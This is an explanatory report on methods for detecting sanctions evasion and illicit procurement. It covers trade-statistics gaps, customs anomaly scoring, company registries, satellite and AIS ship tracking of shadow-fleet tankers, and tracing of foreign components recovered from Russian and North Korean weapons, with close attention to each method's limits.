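|---|---|---|
| Exports that A reports | $10.0 million | $40.0 million |
| Imports that B should report, with transport | $10.6 million | $42.4 million |
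| Imports that B does report | $10.4 million | $12.0 million |
| Gap | $0.2 million | $30.4 million |

After the ban, A recorded exporting $30.4 million worth of bearings to B that did not appear in B's import records. The analyst first looks for innocent explanations. Suppose B recorded $6.0 million of them under a neighbouring product code, another $5.4 million went into a free-trade zone that B leaves out of its statistics, and $2.0 million was still at sea at the end of the year. That leaves $17.0 million worth unexplained, which may have gone to C.

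A's customs service can identify the buyers, who aren't named in the statistics. It checks the export declarations for that code and finds that three of the twelve recipients in B received $15 million worth of bearings between them. All three companies are less than a year old. The analyst can now look them up in B's company register.

The method fails if B's importers declare all the bearings on arrival and then send them on to C, because B will report $42.4 million in imports and there will be no gap. The remaining clue is that B suddenly appears to need four times as many bearings as before. Small purchases are even harder to detect, since a few hundred pressure gauges can fall within the ordinary errors in a national total.

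### Testing a network method on known cases

Looking for a rise in trade through third countries avoids this problem, because it doesn't require the two sets of figures to disagree. Barbaglia and colleagues tested the approach on anti-dumping duties, which are extra taxes on goods that foreign firms sell more cheaply abroad than at home. An exporter can avoid the duty by sending goods through another country and declaring them as that country's products. This rerouting is similar to the kind used to hide purchases for a weapons programme, and the EU has published its investigations, so there are known cases to test against.

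The researchers treated world trade in each product as a network, with countries as points and trade flows as the lines between them. Take a product that China sells to the EU. For every possible third country *k*, they added the value of China's exports to *k* and *k*'s exports to the EU, then summed the results:

*index in month t = Σₖ [value(China → k) + value(k → EU)]*

The index should rise if exporters begin to reroute the product after the EU imposes a duty. To allow for general changes in trade, the researchers compared each product with 121 to 154 products from other categories that faced no duty. They flagged a product when its index differed significantly between months with and without the duty.

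The test covered 18 products from 2010 to 2015. EU authorities had opened investigations into suspected circumvention for 14 of them. The best version of the method flagged 12 of those 14 (86%) at the usual 5% significance level. It also flagged two of the four products that the EU had not investigated.

This is weak evidence that the method works. The method flagged 14 of the 18 products, and a random choice of 14 would include at least 12 of the investigated ones about 20% of the time. Seven of the investigated products were electric motors and generators, so they may not be independent cases. An investigation is only a sign of official suspicion, so the two apparent false alarms could be real circumvention that nobody had looked into.

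A more basic weakness is that the index adds the two legs of the journey instead of checking whether both grew, so it rises when a third country buys more for its own use. It also covers only one intermediate stop, whereas the machine tool in the FATF case passed through at least four countries before reaching Iran. When the researchers had two figures for the same flow, they averaged them, which removes the gap that mirror statistics rely on. They mention separate work by Gara, Giammatteo and Tosti that uses such gaps as a sign of illegal trade. The two approaches could be combined.

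An analyst looking for diversion to Russia could use the method, because the product, the date of the controls and the suspected destination are known. Russia does not publish records of the final shipments into the country, but the intermediate countries might. A one-time purchase of a few hundred parts for a uranium enrichment plant would probably change the trade figures too little to notice.

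### Scoring records without known cases

Most trade datasets have no list of proven cases to learn from. Unsupervised methods don't need one, because they flag records that are unusual. *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data* (Bin Ramli, 2025) applied several such methods to 100,000 Comtrade entries for chemicals that damage the ozone layer and related products.

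The program grouped entries by value and weight, searched for vague descriptions and calculated each entry's price per kilogram. It then marked 1,351 entries with prices far outside the normal range for the same product code. It set aside 63 with very low weights as possible data errors and queued the other 1,288 for customs review, each with a score that combined several of the signs.

An inspector can use the queue to find odd entries, but not to learn how many involve smuggling. Bin Ramli presents a second model as validation. It learned to predict the risk score, and vague descriptions and high value mattered most in its predictions. But the score was built from signs like these, so the second model explains how the program ranks entries and provides no evidence that the ranking is right. A jump in very large trades in early 2021, around the time of a new American law on refrigerant chemicals,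 is not much better evidence, because companies legally stocking up before the restrictions would have caused the same jump.

Comtrade entries are national totals, although the paper calls them shipments, so a customs officer could not use one to identify a container to inspect. The descriptions come from the official product classification, not from the traders, so the word "mixtures" in an entry is not evidence that a smuggler was being evasive.

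Scoring makes more sense on individual declarations, because each result can be traced to a sender and a recipient. It can help a small customs office decide what to inspect first, and it can catch careless lies such as an impossible weight or an absurd price. A procurement network that pays the market price and uses a plausible product code will look normal. Because diversion is rare compared with honest trade, even an accurate score can produce mostly false alarms. The office can learn how often the scores are wrong only by inspecting a random sample of low-scoring shipments as well as the high-scoring ones, and recording what it finds.

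### Company registries

A company register typically lists a firm's address, directors and date of incorporation, and often its shareholders. Many registers are open to anyone, sometimes for a fee. A new company appears soon after it forms, so a register can be more current than bank reports or trade totals. Later changes may not appear until the company's next filing.

Beneficial owners are harder to identify. A 2022 ruling by the EU's highest court ended the general public's automatic right to see member states' ownership registers. In the United States, a March 2025 interim rule limited ownership reporting to foreign companies registered to do business there, according to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026). An American front company therefore no longer has to report its owners to FinCEN. Even when a register lists an owner, that person may be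 a relative of the real owner or someone paid to sign the forms.

Analysts can still trace the links between companies. They draw a network of companies, people, addresses and telephone numbers, with a line between any two that a filing connects. Starting from a sanctioned company, they can then find others with the same director or telephone number, including companies that took over its trade.

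A link between companies, such as a shared address, is stronger evidence when fewer companies share it. If 3,000 companies use the same address, it probably belongs to an agent who sets up companies for a living, and most of the agent's clients will be unrelated. The link is much better evidence when only three companies share the address, particularly if all three also buy the same type of chip. A program that gives both links the same weight will join thousands of mostly unrelated companies into one network too large to be useful.

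The records also tend to be poorest where investigators most need them. FinCEN connected 96% of the money in its Iranian study to companies in Hong Kong, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates, and lists opaque company registers among the reasons Iran uses these places.

### How the UN panel exposed Glocom

The UN Panel of Experts on North Korea combined several kinds of records to expose Glocom, a company that sold battlefield radios and claimed to be Malaysian. The panel's findings became public in February 2017, when Reuters published its own investigation.

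The case began in July 2016, when a country that the panel did not name intercepted an air shipment on its way from China to Eritrea. The shipment contained 45 boxes of military radios and accessories labelled "Glocom". Glocom's website advertised more than 30 radio systems for military and paramilitary customers and gave an address in the Little India district of Kuala Lumpur.

Malaysia had no registered company called Glocom. But the registration record for Glocom's website led to a real Malaysian company, International Global System, and the site's contact details led to another, International Golden Services. Both had North Korean shareholders and directors. One shareholder of International Global System, Ryang Su Nyo, was also a director of Pan Systems Pyongyang, the North Korean firm the panel identified as Glocom's operator.

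Invoices and other documents then connected the companies to purchases. Pan Systems Pyongyang had used bank accounts, front companies and agents, mostly in China and Malaysia, to buy components and sell finished radios. The panel also concluded that North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency controlled the business. It based this on unpublished information, so an outsider with the same company and web records could not have confirmed it.

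Much of the evidence had been available for years. The website dated from 2009, and Glocom had exhibited at Malaysian arms fairs since 2006. A search of the Malaysian register for North Korean directors could in principle have found International Global System before the seizure. It would also have found ordinary businesses, because North Koreans could then enter Malaysia without a visa and some of them worked there legally. Investigators learned which company to look for from the label on the boxes.

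## Tracking ships that hide their position or cargo

Glocom's radios travelled by air, but heavy cargo such as crude oil or artillery shells usually goes by sea. A ship is harder to hide than a company because its voyages take days or weeks, it has to use a port, and it is large enough for a satellite to photograph. Investigators can therefore compare a ship's reported voyage with where it went.

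### What ships broadcast

Ships use a radio system called the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to avoid collisions. It broadcasts each ship's name, identification numbers, position, course and speed, and a destination that the crew types in. Nearby ships, shore stations and satellites pick up the signal, and commercial firms sell the data. International rules require AIS on passenger ships and on cargo ships of 300 gross tons or more that sail between countries. One of the identification numbers, issued under a scheme run by the UN's shipping agency, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), stays with the hull for life, so an analyst can follow a tanker through changes of name, owner and flag.

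The Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts a ship's identity and position, depends on the crew to report honestly. Investigators look for gaps in a ship's AIS signal, false positions and transfers between ships at sea, all of which can also have innocent causes.

A ship may be missing from AIS data because its crew switched off the transmitter before entering a port under sanctions. But many smaller vessels don't have to carry AIS, satellites receive the signals poorly in some coastal waters, and some governments restrict the data from shore stations. A captain may also lawfully switch off the transmitter where pirates could use it to find the ship.

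Some ships broadcast a false position. Military jamming of satellite navigation can also make ships with nothing to hide appear somewhere they are not, though it usually disturbs many ships in one area at once. Other ships broadcast a false identity. The Maritime Executive's *Norwegian Shipowners Call on IMO to Address ID Theft of Scrapped Vessels* covers "zombie" tankers, which use the identities of scrapped ships.

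In a ship-to-ship transfer, two tankers lie side by side while one pumps oil into the other, which makes the oil's origin harder to trace. In AIS data, this appears as two tracks that meet and stay together for hours, or as one tanker stopping for no obvious reason if its partner isn't transmitting. Honest companies also make these transfers, often because the largest tankers are too big for the loading port. FleetLeaks' *Russia Shifts Oil Exports to Sanctioned Tankers in September* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the maritime data firm Windward, reports that 33 Russian cargoes went through at least one transfer in September. They held 11.6 million barrels, about 8% of Russia's seaborne oil exports.

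### What satellites add

Satellites can detect a ship whether or not it broadcasts its position. The main types of satellite differ in how much detail they show and how often they pass over the same area.

| Type | Detail | Time between passes | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar (Europe's Sentinel-1) | About 20 m | 12 days for one satellite, about 6 for two | Misses most boats under 15 m; covers little of the open ocean |
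| Optical (Europe's Sentinel-2) | 10 m | 5 days for two satellites | Needs daylight and a clear sky |
| Commercial optical | About 30 cm at best | Often a day or less, if a customer orders the image | Needs daylight and a clear sky; costs money |
| Night-light (the American VIIRS sensor) | 375–750 m | About a day | Detects mainly brightly lit fishing boats |
| Radio-frequency | No image; locates a transmitter, often to within a few kilometres | Depends on how many satellites the operator has | The crew can switch off the transmitter |

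Radar imaging works at night and through cloud, so it is the most reliable way to search a large area. Radio-frequency satellites can detect ships that have turned off AIS, because their crews normally keep the navigation radar on to avoid collisions. Several satellites flying together receive each radar pulse at slightly different times, and the operator uses those differences to calculate where it came from. These methods don't give the ship's name, so the analyst then compares the ships in an image with the ones that were broadcasting on AIS.

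### Matching a hull to a broadcast track

Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, did this for coastal waters around the world. They adapted a matching method from Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*. It works as follows:

1. A program searches the radar image for pixels much brighter than the surrounding sea. It flags a pixel if its brightness exceeds *μ + nσ*, where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the brightness around it. The researchers set *n* between 14 and 24, depending on the satellite and the period.
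2. A neural network checks whether the bright spot is a real object and estimates its length, with a typical error of about 22 metres.
3. AIS messages rarely arrive at the exact moment of the image. The program therefore takes each ship's positions before and after it and works out where the ship probably was, using maps built from a year of ship movements.
4. Each possible pairing of a broadcasting ship and a detected hull gets a score, *p × L_detect × L_match*. Here *p* is how probable it is that the ship was at that spot, *L_detect* is the chance that the radar would have detected it, and *L_match* reflects how well the two lengths agree.
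5. The program accepts the best pairing, removes both from the list and repeats until no remaining score is high enough. Any hull left over is "not publicly tracked".

Suppose a radar image shows two hulls close together, one about 240 metres long and the other about 90. A 245-metre tanker broadcast its position ten minutes before the image and ten minutes after. The shorter hull is slightly nearer to the tanker's expected position, so its *p* is 0.03, compared with 0.02 for the longer one. *L_detect* is 0.95 for both, because it depends on the tanker. But *L_match* is 0.9 for the longer hull and only 0.01 for the shorter. The scores are 0.0171 and 0.0003, so the program assigns the tanker to the longer hull. No other ship was broadcasting nearby, which leaves the 90-metre hull unmatched. (All these numbers are invented.)

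The analyst still has to find out why the shorter ship wasn't broadcasting. Individual matches can also be wrong. Paolo and colleagues estimated that the images should contain 17 million detections of broadcasting ships, then chose the minimum score that produced that many matches. This makes the total plausible but doesn't show that each match is correct.

### What the satellite studies found

The best-known early study, *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea* (Park et al., 2020), combined AIS with radar, optical and night-light images. It found that more than 900 vessels of Chinese origin fished illegally in waters off North Korea in 2017, and more than 700 in 2018. These fleets were mostly invisible on AIS.

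Kroodsma and colleagues then used radar to search the open ocean for longliners, boats that fish with long lines of baited hooks. Between September 2019 and January 2020, vessels that did not broadcast their positions accounted for about 35% of longline activity north of Madagascar but only 10% near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands.

The 2024 study was much larger. It covered the 15% of the ocean that contains more than three-quarters of industrial activity, using radar images from 2017 to 2021 and 53 billion AIS messages. The program detected over 95% of ships longer than 50 metres, and the researchers estimate that at most about 2% of its detections were false. Between 72% and 76% of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, compared with 21% to 30% of other vessels, mostly transport and energy ships.

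Paolo and colleagues also found that most of the undisclosed fishing around North Korea was off the peninsula's west coast, not in the eastern waters Park's team had studied. It peaked every May, when China bans fishing in its own waters, and fell by 85% when North Korea closed its borders during the pandemic. The timing suggests that many of the boats were Chinese, though radar cannot show nationality.

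The figure for transport and energy ships matters most to a sanctions investigator. If about a quarter of them are missing from public tracking, a missing signal alone is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Most of the missing ships were in Asian waters where satellites receive AIS signals poorly, so many may have been broadcasting normally. A missing signal is stronger evidence if the ship disappears where nearby ships remain visible, then reappears with more cargo.

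The method is also less suited to sanctions work than to monitoring fishing. It ignores everything within a kilometre of the shore, removes ships that stay at anchor for a long time, and detects fewer ships when they are less than a kilometre apart, so it may miss ships that are in port or transferring cargo. Investigators who already suspect a particular port usually order sharper images of it.

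### Munitions from North Korea to Russia

Images of ports were the main evidence for how many munitions shipments North Korea sent to Russia. Four Russian cargo ships collected containers at the North Korean port of Rajin and took them to Russia's Pacific coast, usually with their AIS transponders switched off. CSIS, a think tank in Washington, followed such voyages in hundreds of commercial satellite images. The Open Source Centre counted at least 64 shipments between September 2023 and March 2025. Reuters, which worked with the centre, put the total at nearly 16,000 containers.

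*Inside the Pipeline* (2026), by the Russian investigative news outlet IStories, explains how the centre made its count. For 41 voyages, analysts had images of the ships unloading in Russia. For the other 23, they had only images of Rajin, so they compared the number of containers loaded with the number left on the pier. They also built 3D models of the ships to check how many containers each could carry.

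The number of shells is much less certain, because the images did not show what was inside the containers. The centre relied on Ukrainian sources for the mix of shells and rockets, and estimated a total of between 4.2 million and 5.8 million rounds. Russian soldiers' photographs of North Korean ammunition confirm that shells were reaching the front, but not how many each ship carried.

IStories later obtained the ships' movement logs, which provided a rare check on the satellite count. Working with the centre, it raised the total to at least 112 voyages by January 2026. The logs revealed 32 deliveries the centre had missed, or 29% of the new total. The centre had already warned that its count was low because bad weather often hid the ports. The logs were not reliable on their own either, since they listed more than 100 voyages to Busan in South Korea, where port records show no visits by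 these ships.

The analysts also knew where to look, because Ukrainian and American officials had disclosed the shipments in autumn 2023. After that, the search involved only a few ships and ports.

### Tankers that evade oil sanctions

Oil sales can finance the purchases described in earlier sections. To get around Western sanctions and price caps, Russia moves much of its oil in a "shadow fleet" of ageing tankers with obscure owners. According to the *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) from KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, these tankers carried 3.6 million of the 5.4 million barrels a day that Russia exported by sea in October 2026. The shadow fleet made up 184 of the 285 tankers in use, and 93% of these 184 were more than 15 years old. The destination was unknown for 47% of the fleet's shipments.

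Governments have identified most of these ships. Wickenden (2026), in *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, found that sanctioned shadow tankers carried 60% of Russia's seaborne oil that month, while unsanctioned ones carried only about 3%. Both figures exclude any shadow tankers that analysts mistook for ordinary ones.

Identifying a ship does not stop it from sailing. Britain's Foreign Office says that tankers under British sanctions loaded 28% less oil in the year after designation, and that about 200 shadow vessels had stopped trading or had to anchor (Schuler, 2026, *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil*). Sanctions probably explain much of this, but some older tankers would have retired anyway.

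Many shadow tankers have also used false flags, claiming registration in a country that never registered them. An investigator can check this by asking the country. The IMO's database listed 587 false-flag ships of all kinds in November 2026, up from 529 in April, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026). But in Russia's shadow fleet, Wickenden counted only 40 at the end of October, down from 112 a year earlier. Many tankers had moved to the Russian register. Russian-flagged ships carried 47% of the shadow fleet's oil in October 2026, up from 6% a year earlier.

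This makes the ships easier to identify but harder to stop. On the high seas, a warship can generally board a foreign ship only if the flag state agrees or there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is stateless or flying a false flag. A navy has no such grounds for boarding a tanker that is really on the Russian register.

### What boardings have confirmed

A boarding tests the evidence from tracking, because officers can inspect the ship's papers and cargo. In December 2025 American forces seized the tanker *Skipper* off Venezuela, and Guyana said that the ship had been flying its flag falsely. EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers* reports that governments seized more than a dozen tankers in 2026. Three boardings that year show what officers could establish:

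| Tanker | Boarded | What officers found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Smyrtos* | June, English Channel | 113,404.5 tonnes of Russian crude | Still at anchor off southern England in December |
| *Midag* | 13 November, Mediterranean | A false flag | Allowed to sail on |
| *Soufia 1* | 1 December, Arabian Sea | No valid flag and no cargo | Allowed to sail on |

The *Midag* details come from The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026). gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) reports that the EU's naval force suspected *Soufia 1* was stateless because of information from maritime authorities and commercial sources. Registration documents and further enquiries confirmed this. But the tanker was empty, so the boarding could not test whether it carried Russian oil. The right to check a ship's nationality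 also does not by itself allow a navy to seize the ship for breaking sanctions.

None of the three boardings refuted the original suspicion. That doesn't show how often tracking is wrong, because navies board the ships they have the strongest evidence against. As with customs scoring, measuring the error rate would require inspecting less suspicious ships too.

### Cargo that ship tracking misses

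Ship tracking works best when the whole ship is used for the forbidden trade, as with a tanker of Russian crude or a freighter full of artillery shells. It is little help in finding a few boxes on an ordinary container ship, which may carry thousands of containers for hundreds of customers. The crew has no reason to turn off AIS or avoid scheduled ports, and may know nothing about the goods. In 2003, for example, the Khan network sent centrifuge parts to Libya in containers on a commercial cargo ship, the *BBC China*.

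Many of the parts that weapons programmes buy don't need to travel by ship. The antennas and navigation sensors that Hayes and Conflict Armament Research found in missiles and drones fit in an air-freight parcel, and several hundred pressure gauges would fill part of one container. An investigator looking for such goods has to start from sales records, customs declarations or a tip, and can use a ship's track only after learning which ship carried them.

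## Tracing parts recovered from weapons

Electronics that inspectors could not have found on a container ship sometimes turn up later in missile wreckage. A chip often carries its maker's name, a model number and a date, and the maker may have records of who bought that batch. Component tracing starts from these marks and follows the part from the factory to the last identifiable buyer.

Conflict Armament Research has done this work with the Ukrainian authorities since 2018. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, it has documented well over 12,000 components from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons. By April 2025 it had sent manufacturers more than 1,500 requests for information.

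### How a trace works

The steps below combine *Field Work*, by Conflict Armament Research (CAR), with the account by Hayes and CAR. The deadlines come from a briefing that CAR's Damien Spleeters gave to a US export-control advisory committee, as the trade newsletter WTTL reported.

1. Investigators photograph the weapon and its parts, and record the date and place. They don't base a case on pictures from social media, because the origin of such pictures is hard to verify.
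2. They copy every marking into a database called iTrace.
3. They read the part's date code, which may give the week as well as the year of production.
4. They send the manufacturer a trace request with the markings, photographs and context. The manufacturer has 28 days to answer, then another 28 to correct a written summary of its answer.
5. If the manufacturer names a buyer, they try to establish who held the part next, and continue until a company can't or won't say.
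6. They compare many traces and look for companies that appear in more than one.

The figures above amount to roughly one request for every eight components. Some parts are untraceable, and asking about all the others would overburden the manufacturers and governments that have to search their files. Spleeters said that some manufacturers will name their distributors only if the names are not published.

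### What date marks reveal

A weapon can't have been assembled before its newest part was made. Only half of the parts in the North Korean missile that hit Kharkiv in January 2024 had identifiable date codes, but these were enough for Conflict Armament Research's *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* (2024) to conclude that North Korea could not have assembled it before March 2023. Assembly, transfer to Russia and launch therefore took ten months at most.

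Sometimes the weapon itself is marked with a date. Investigators found the number 113 on parts of a missile used in August 2024. Conflict Armament Research's *North Korean missiles produced in 2024 used in Ukraine* (2024) interprets this as the year 113 in North Korea's Juche calendar, which is 2024.

A recent manufacturing date also limits how long the supply chain can have taken. *Understanding the Short Life Cycle of a Shahed UAV* (Conflict Armament Research, 2023) describes an Iranian Shahed-136 drone that Ukrainian forces recovered on 22 April 2023. The drone contained a voltage converter that a Chinese company had made between 9 and 15 January that year. In a little over three months, someone had bought the converter, built it into a drone and got the drone to the front, which requires a regular supplier.

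Manufacture dates can also separate new purchases from old stock. In March 2023, investigators first saw a part made after the invasion, according to Conflict Armament Research's *Ukraine*. Until then, every foreign part they had examined in a Russian weapon could have come from stocks built up before the new sanctions. Old stock can no longer explain many of the parts. *Western-Made Parts in Russian Drones* (Daly, 2026) describes a Geran-2, a Russian-built Shahed, that struck Ivano-Frankivsk in March 2026 and contained an American company's chip dated November 2025. An old date proves less, because a chip made in 2021 could have sat in a distributor's warehouse until it was shipped to Russia in 2023.

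In the Kh-69 cruise missile mentioned in the first section, the Russian share rose from 29% of parts dated 2021 to 90% of those dated 2023. Some of this rise probably reflects rapid replacement of foreign parts, but delivery times could produce a similar pattern. The factory built the missile between April and June 2024. A Russian part made in late 2023 could easily have arrived by then, while a foreign part of the same age might still have been with a distributor in Hong Kong. The newest parts in a weapon will therefore tend to be domestic even if the factory's sources haven't changed.

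The missile's other parts also suggest a slower change. Just over half of the 466 parts in the dated sample were foreign. Russian firms made 30 of the 39 MOSFETs, a common type of transistor, but only 20 of the 71 voltage converters.

Comparing two weapons of the same model from different years avoids much of the delivery problem. UNITED24 Media reported that an Iskander ballistic missile from 2025 had fewer European and American parts than one from 2022, and more from Russia and Belarus. Daly compared the Ivano-Frankivsk drone with one from February 2025 and found that Chinese parts had replaced some of the simpler Western ones. Both drones had an interface chip from a British company, but the older drone's chip was made in 2023 and the newer drone's in 2025. These comparisons are small, but they suggest that Russia is replacing simpler Western parts while still buying new Western chips.

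### Following a part to its last known buyer

The two components mentioned in the first section were found in three North Korean missiles, one documented in March 2024 and two in September 2024. Investigators traced the components to a Hong Kong distributor and three Chinese wholesalers. The newer component dated from March 2021, and its European manufacturer exported it the following month.

The trade records listed the wholesalers as end users. Wholesalers resell what they buy, so someone should have asked who the next buyer was. Kim Jong Il, then North Korea's leader, had reportedly visited one of the three, "Wholesaler A", in the mid-2000s. A check on the company before the sale might have found this, but the European manufacturer dealt with the distributor, not with the wholesaler.

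The same weakness appears in a trace of an Austrian motion sensor. Kyiv Independent's *Investigation* follows the sensor, made in 2024, to a Geran-2 drone that landed in Ukraine in 2025 without exploding. The manufacturer, ams-OSRAM, said the sensor went to a company in Hong Kong in July 2024 and then to a Chinese company it considered the end user. ams-OSRAM's contracts prohibited military use.

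The journalists also had leaked Russian customs records, which listed no shipments of the manufacturer's products after early 2024. They concluded that the sensor had probably entered Russia inside a larger Chinese device, such as the servo drive in which Ukrainian analysts found it. If so, the Chinese company may have been a genuine end user, and the diversion happened when someone sold the finished drive. A Bosch spark plug in the same drone arrived inside a Chinese engine. Bosch had made and sold the plug in China, so it never crossed a European border.

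Traces can also connect weapons from different wars. In 2023 investigators found a Japanese component in a Shahed drone in Ukraine. The component was the same model that a UN panel had seen in drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019. According to the manufacturer's records, both components came from a batch that went to a Hong Kong company in 2017, with a Chinese electronics firm as the supposed end user. The Hong Kong company was not under sanctions then but is now.

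### Where traces meet

A single trace often ends with a distributor that has thousands of customers. Investigators learn more by comparing traces. Conflict Armament Research did this and found that many supply chains ran through the same few large distributors. No manufacturer could have seen this pattern, because each knew only about its own sales.

The finding needs careful interpretation, because a large distributor will appear in many traces simply by selling a lot of parts. If one distributor handles 30% of all sales of a certain chip, it would appear in about 30 of every 100 traces even if weapons makers picked their chips at random from all those sold. A wholesaler with 0.1% of the market would appear in about one trace per thousand, so two appearances in a hundred would be much more suspicious.

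"Wholesaler B" had bought both the parts found in North Korean missiles in March 2024 and those found in September 2024. Investigators look for such repetition, but the parts shared a manufacturer and a distributor, so the two results are not independent. The names of the large distributors are not public, so outsiders can't compare the number of traces with each company's market share, and other manufacturers can't use the finding to check their own sales.

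The last step into Russia is much more scattered. According to UNITED24 Media, trade data from January 2024 to March 2025 contained at least 672 shipments of sanctioned European-made components to Russia from 178 companies, most of them registered in China and Hong Kong. That averages fewer than four shipments per company, so an agency that watches only the final sellers has to track many small firms.

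Ukraine's military intelligence service, however, assumes that Russia usually orders German transistors from Germany through dummy companies, as Oshuev and Berdnyk (2026) report in *Ukraine war* for the German broadcaster DW. The German sanctions lawyer Viktor Winkler also told them that direct criminal shipments had become more common. Customs records seen by the Kyiv Independent support the Asian route, since they list wholesalers in China, Hong Kong and Turkey as the senders of Infineon products in 2024. But a smuggler shipping from Germany would be unlikely to declare the goods accurately. The wreckage can't show the route either, because a transistor has the same markings whichever way it travelled.

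Investigators can also look for parts that different weapons share. Conflict Armament Research's *Component commonalities in advanced Russian weapon systems* (2022) found identical computer boards, with the same foreign components, in a Kh-101 cruise missile and a Ka-52 helicopter. Investigators who identify the company buying parts for such a board have found a supplier to both weapons. KB Navis, which makes the navigation unit found in several Russian missiles, is one such company.

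### Ukraine's official counts

Ukraine's military intelligence service publishes a database of foreign parts found in enemy weapons. Its totals come from War & Sanctions' *Components in the aggressor`s weapon* (2025), DroneXL (2026) and LB.ua's *DIU identifies more than 5,800 foreign components in Russian weapons* (2026).

| Date | Foreign components | Weapon systems | Components per system |
|---|---|---|---|
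| 27 June 2025 | 4,876 | 170 | 28.7 |
| 2 March 2026 | 5,534 | 190 | 29.1 |
| August 2026 | 5,816 | 202 | 28.8 |

The number of components rose by 19% in fourteen months, but so did the number of weapon systems, and the average per system barely changed. The component count rose mostly because the analysts took apart more weapons, so the increase is not evidence that Russia is importing more.

The totals also count types of part, not individual pieces. The database had 137 German entries in March 2026, about 50 of them transistors. Ukrainian intelligence says each Geran drone's control system uses eight to twelve German-made transistors. Russia planned to build 40,000 Geran-2 drones a year, which would take 320,000 to 480,000 transistors. A few entries may represent hundreds of thousands of pieces, while another may represent a single pump that a mechanic fitted.

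Oshuev and Berdnyk write that hundreds of thousands of German parts "have been found" in Russian drones, but that number comes from this multiplication, not from counting parts in wreckage. The number is plausible, since the Kyiv Independent reports that Russia was building about 3,000 of the drones a month by the end of 2025. Ukraine's figure of more than 100,000 foreign parts in the weapons used in one October 2025 attack must also be an estimate, because nobody could have collected that many parts from exploded drones and missiles.

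Counts for individual weapons are hard to compare too. In November 2026 Ukraine's foreign minister said that an Iskander-M missile had more than 147 foreign components, a Geran-5 drone more than 115 and a Geran-4 more than 46, according to h.ua's *Сибіга* (2026). Ukrainian analysts had earlier counted 294 in a simpler drone, a Geran-2 from Russia's Alabuga plant, but 112 in one from the Kupol plant, which relied more on Chinese-made equipment. If analysts count a finished Chinese device as one part but count each foreign chip on a Russian circuit board separately, the drone with the lower total could be just as dependent on imports.

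B4Ukraine's *78% of Iskander Navigation Microelectronics Are US-Origin* (2026) presents an analysis by the Ukrainian watchdog NAKO, which also found that 9.4% of the identified parts were Japanese, 6.3% Taiwanese and 6.3% Swiss. These percentages could come from a sample of as few as 32 parts, which is enough to show that the navigation system depends on American chips, but not how many Russia buys. NAKO argues that governments should focus on the parts a particular weapon can't do without, rather than try to stop every flow of electronics. A list of part types is well suited to that purpose.

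### What manufacturers say

Hayes and Conflict Armament Research found no evidence that any manufacturer had exported missile or drone parts directly to Iran or North Korea, or to Russia since the 2022 invasion. They also did not find that manufacturers knew of the military use before selling. Manufacturers and governments often reply that the parts were not under export controls at the time of sale.

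Many replies describe how quickly a manufacturer loses track of its goods. In January 2025, investigators traced a signal relay from a North Korean missile to a company in the EU. The company said the relay had many civilian uses, and that the company sold through several distributors and could not control resale, including online. It also mass-produced such parts without serial numbers. A batch number can narrow the search, but if the batch went to ten distributors, the manufacturer can't tell which of them sold the relay found in the missile.

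Infineon makes about 30 billion chips a year, so even 480,000 transistors for drones would be about one in 60,000, too few to stand out in its total sales. The company says that it stopped deliveries to Russia in 2022 and bans resale there in its distribution agreements. It also says that it cuts off a customer when it has reliable evidence of trade with Russia, but this policy depends on someone else finding the evidence.

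Other companies suggested routes that would leave no recent sale to find. Würth Elektronik said Russia might be using stock from before the sanctions. TDK Electronics said someone could take parts out of imported washing machines, refrigerators or cars. An American commerce secretary made a similar claim about household appliances in 2022, but Hayes and Conflict Armament Research report no evidence that directly supports it. Rheinmetall, asked about fuel pumps from its subsidiary Pierburg, said German customs had told it in January 2024 that pumps made in July 2020 for the car-repair market had reached Russia, but that it did not know who had exported them.

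### Counterfeits, damaged marks and uneven samples

Some manufacturers reply that the part isn't theirs. Bosch denied making a fuel pump found in a Geran-3 drone and suggested it was counterfeit, though it accepted that a switch in another drone was genuine. REMA Group and Diotec Semiconductor also denied that parts were theirs after seeing photographs, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Geran-2 Drones Almost Entirely Assembled from Western Components*. Conflict Armament Research has confirmed with other manufacturers that some recovered parts are counterfeit.

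A counterfeit part usually ends the trace, because the company named on it never sold it. But a manufacturer also has an interest in denying that it made a part found in a weapon, and a photograph may not be enough to check the denial. Ukraine's sanctions envoy, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, has urged manufacturers to send staff to Kyiv to examine identifying information on the parts.

Daly reports that many markings in the drones from 2025 and 2026 had been deliberately damaged, and that analysts sometimes needed forensic reconstruction to read them. But a Ukrainian intelligence representative told DW that Russian manufacturers leave the original marks in place, according to UNITED24 Media. Practice may differ between factories or suppliers. Investigators can still identify many parts, but deliberate removal would tend to hide the suppliers that most want to stay hidden.

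Even an intact mark may not show where a part was made. A brand may have its headquarters in one country and its chip factory in another, so an "American" chip may never have been in the United States. Investigators examined nearly 2,000 parts from 20 Shahed-type drones and identified the brand of just over 1,400. All but 15 of those were foreign, but the origin of the rest, more than a quarter of the sample, is unknown.

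The sample also depends on which parts survive an explosion and which ones investigators can reach. Most of the electronic parts documented from the Kharkiv missile came from its navigation system, whereas investigators can completely take apart a drone that lands intact. Differences between the parts documented from each would therefore partly reflect how badly each was damaged.

### Finding parts before the weapon is used

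Tracing usually begins after an attack. The Shahed converter was close to a best case because investigators documented the drone ten days after its recovery. If they had sent a trace request that day, the manufacturer's first deadline would have been 30 May 2023, about twenty weeks after it made the converter. The older part in the North Korean missiles had left Europe more than six years before investigators found it. By then a wholesaler could have closed, changed its name or thrown away its records.

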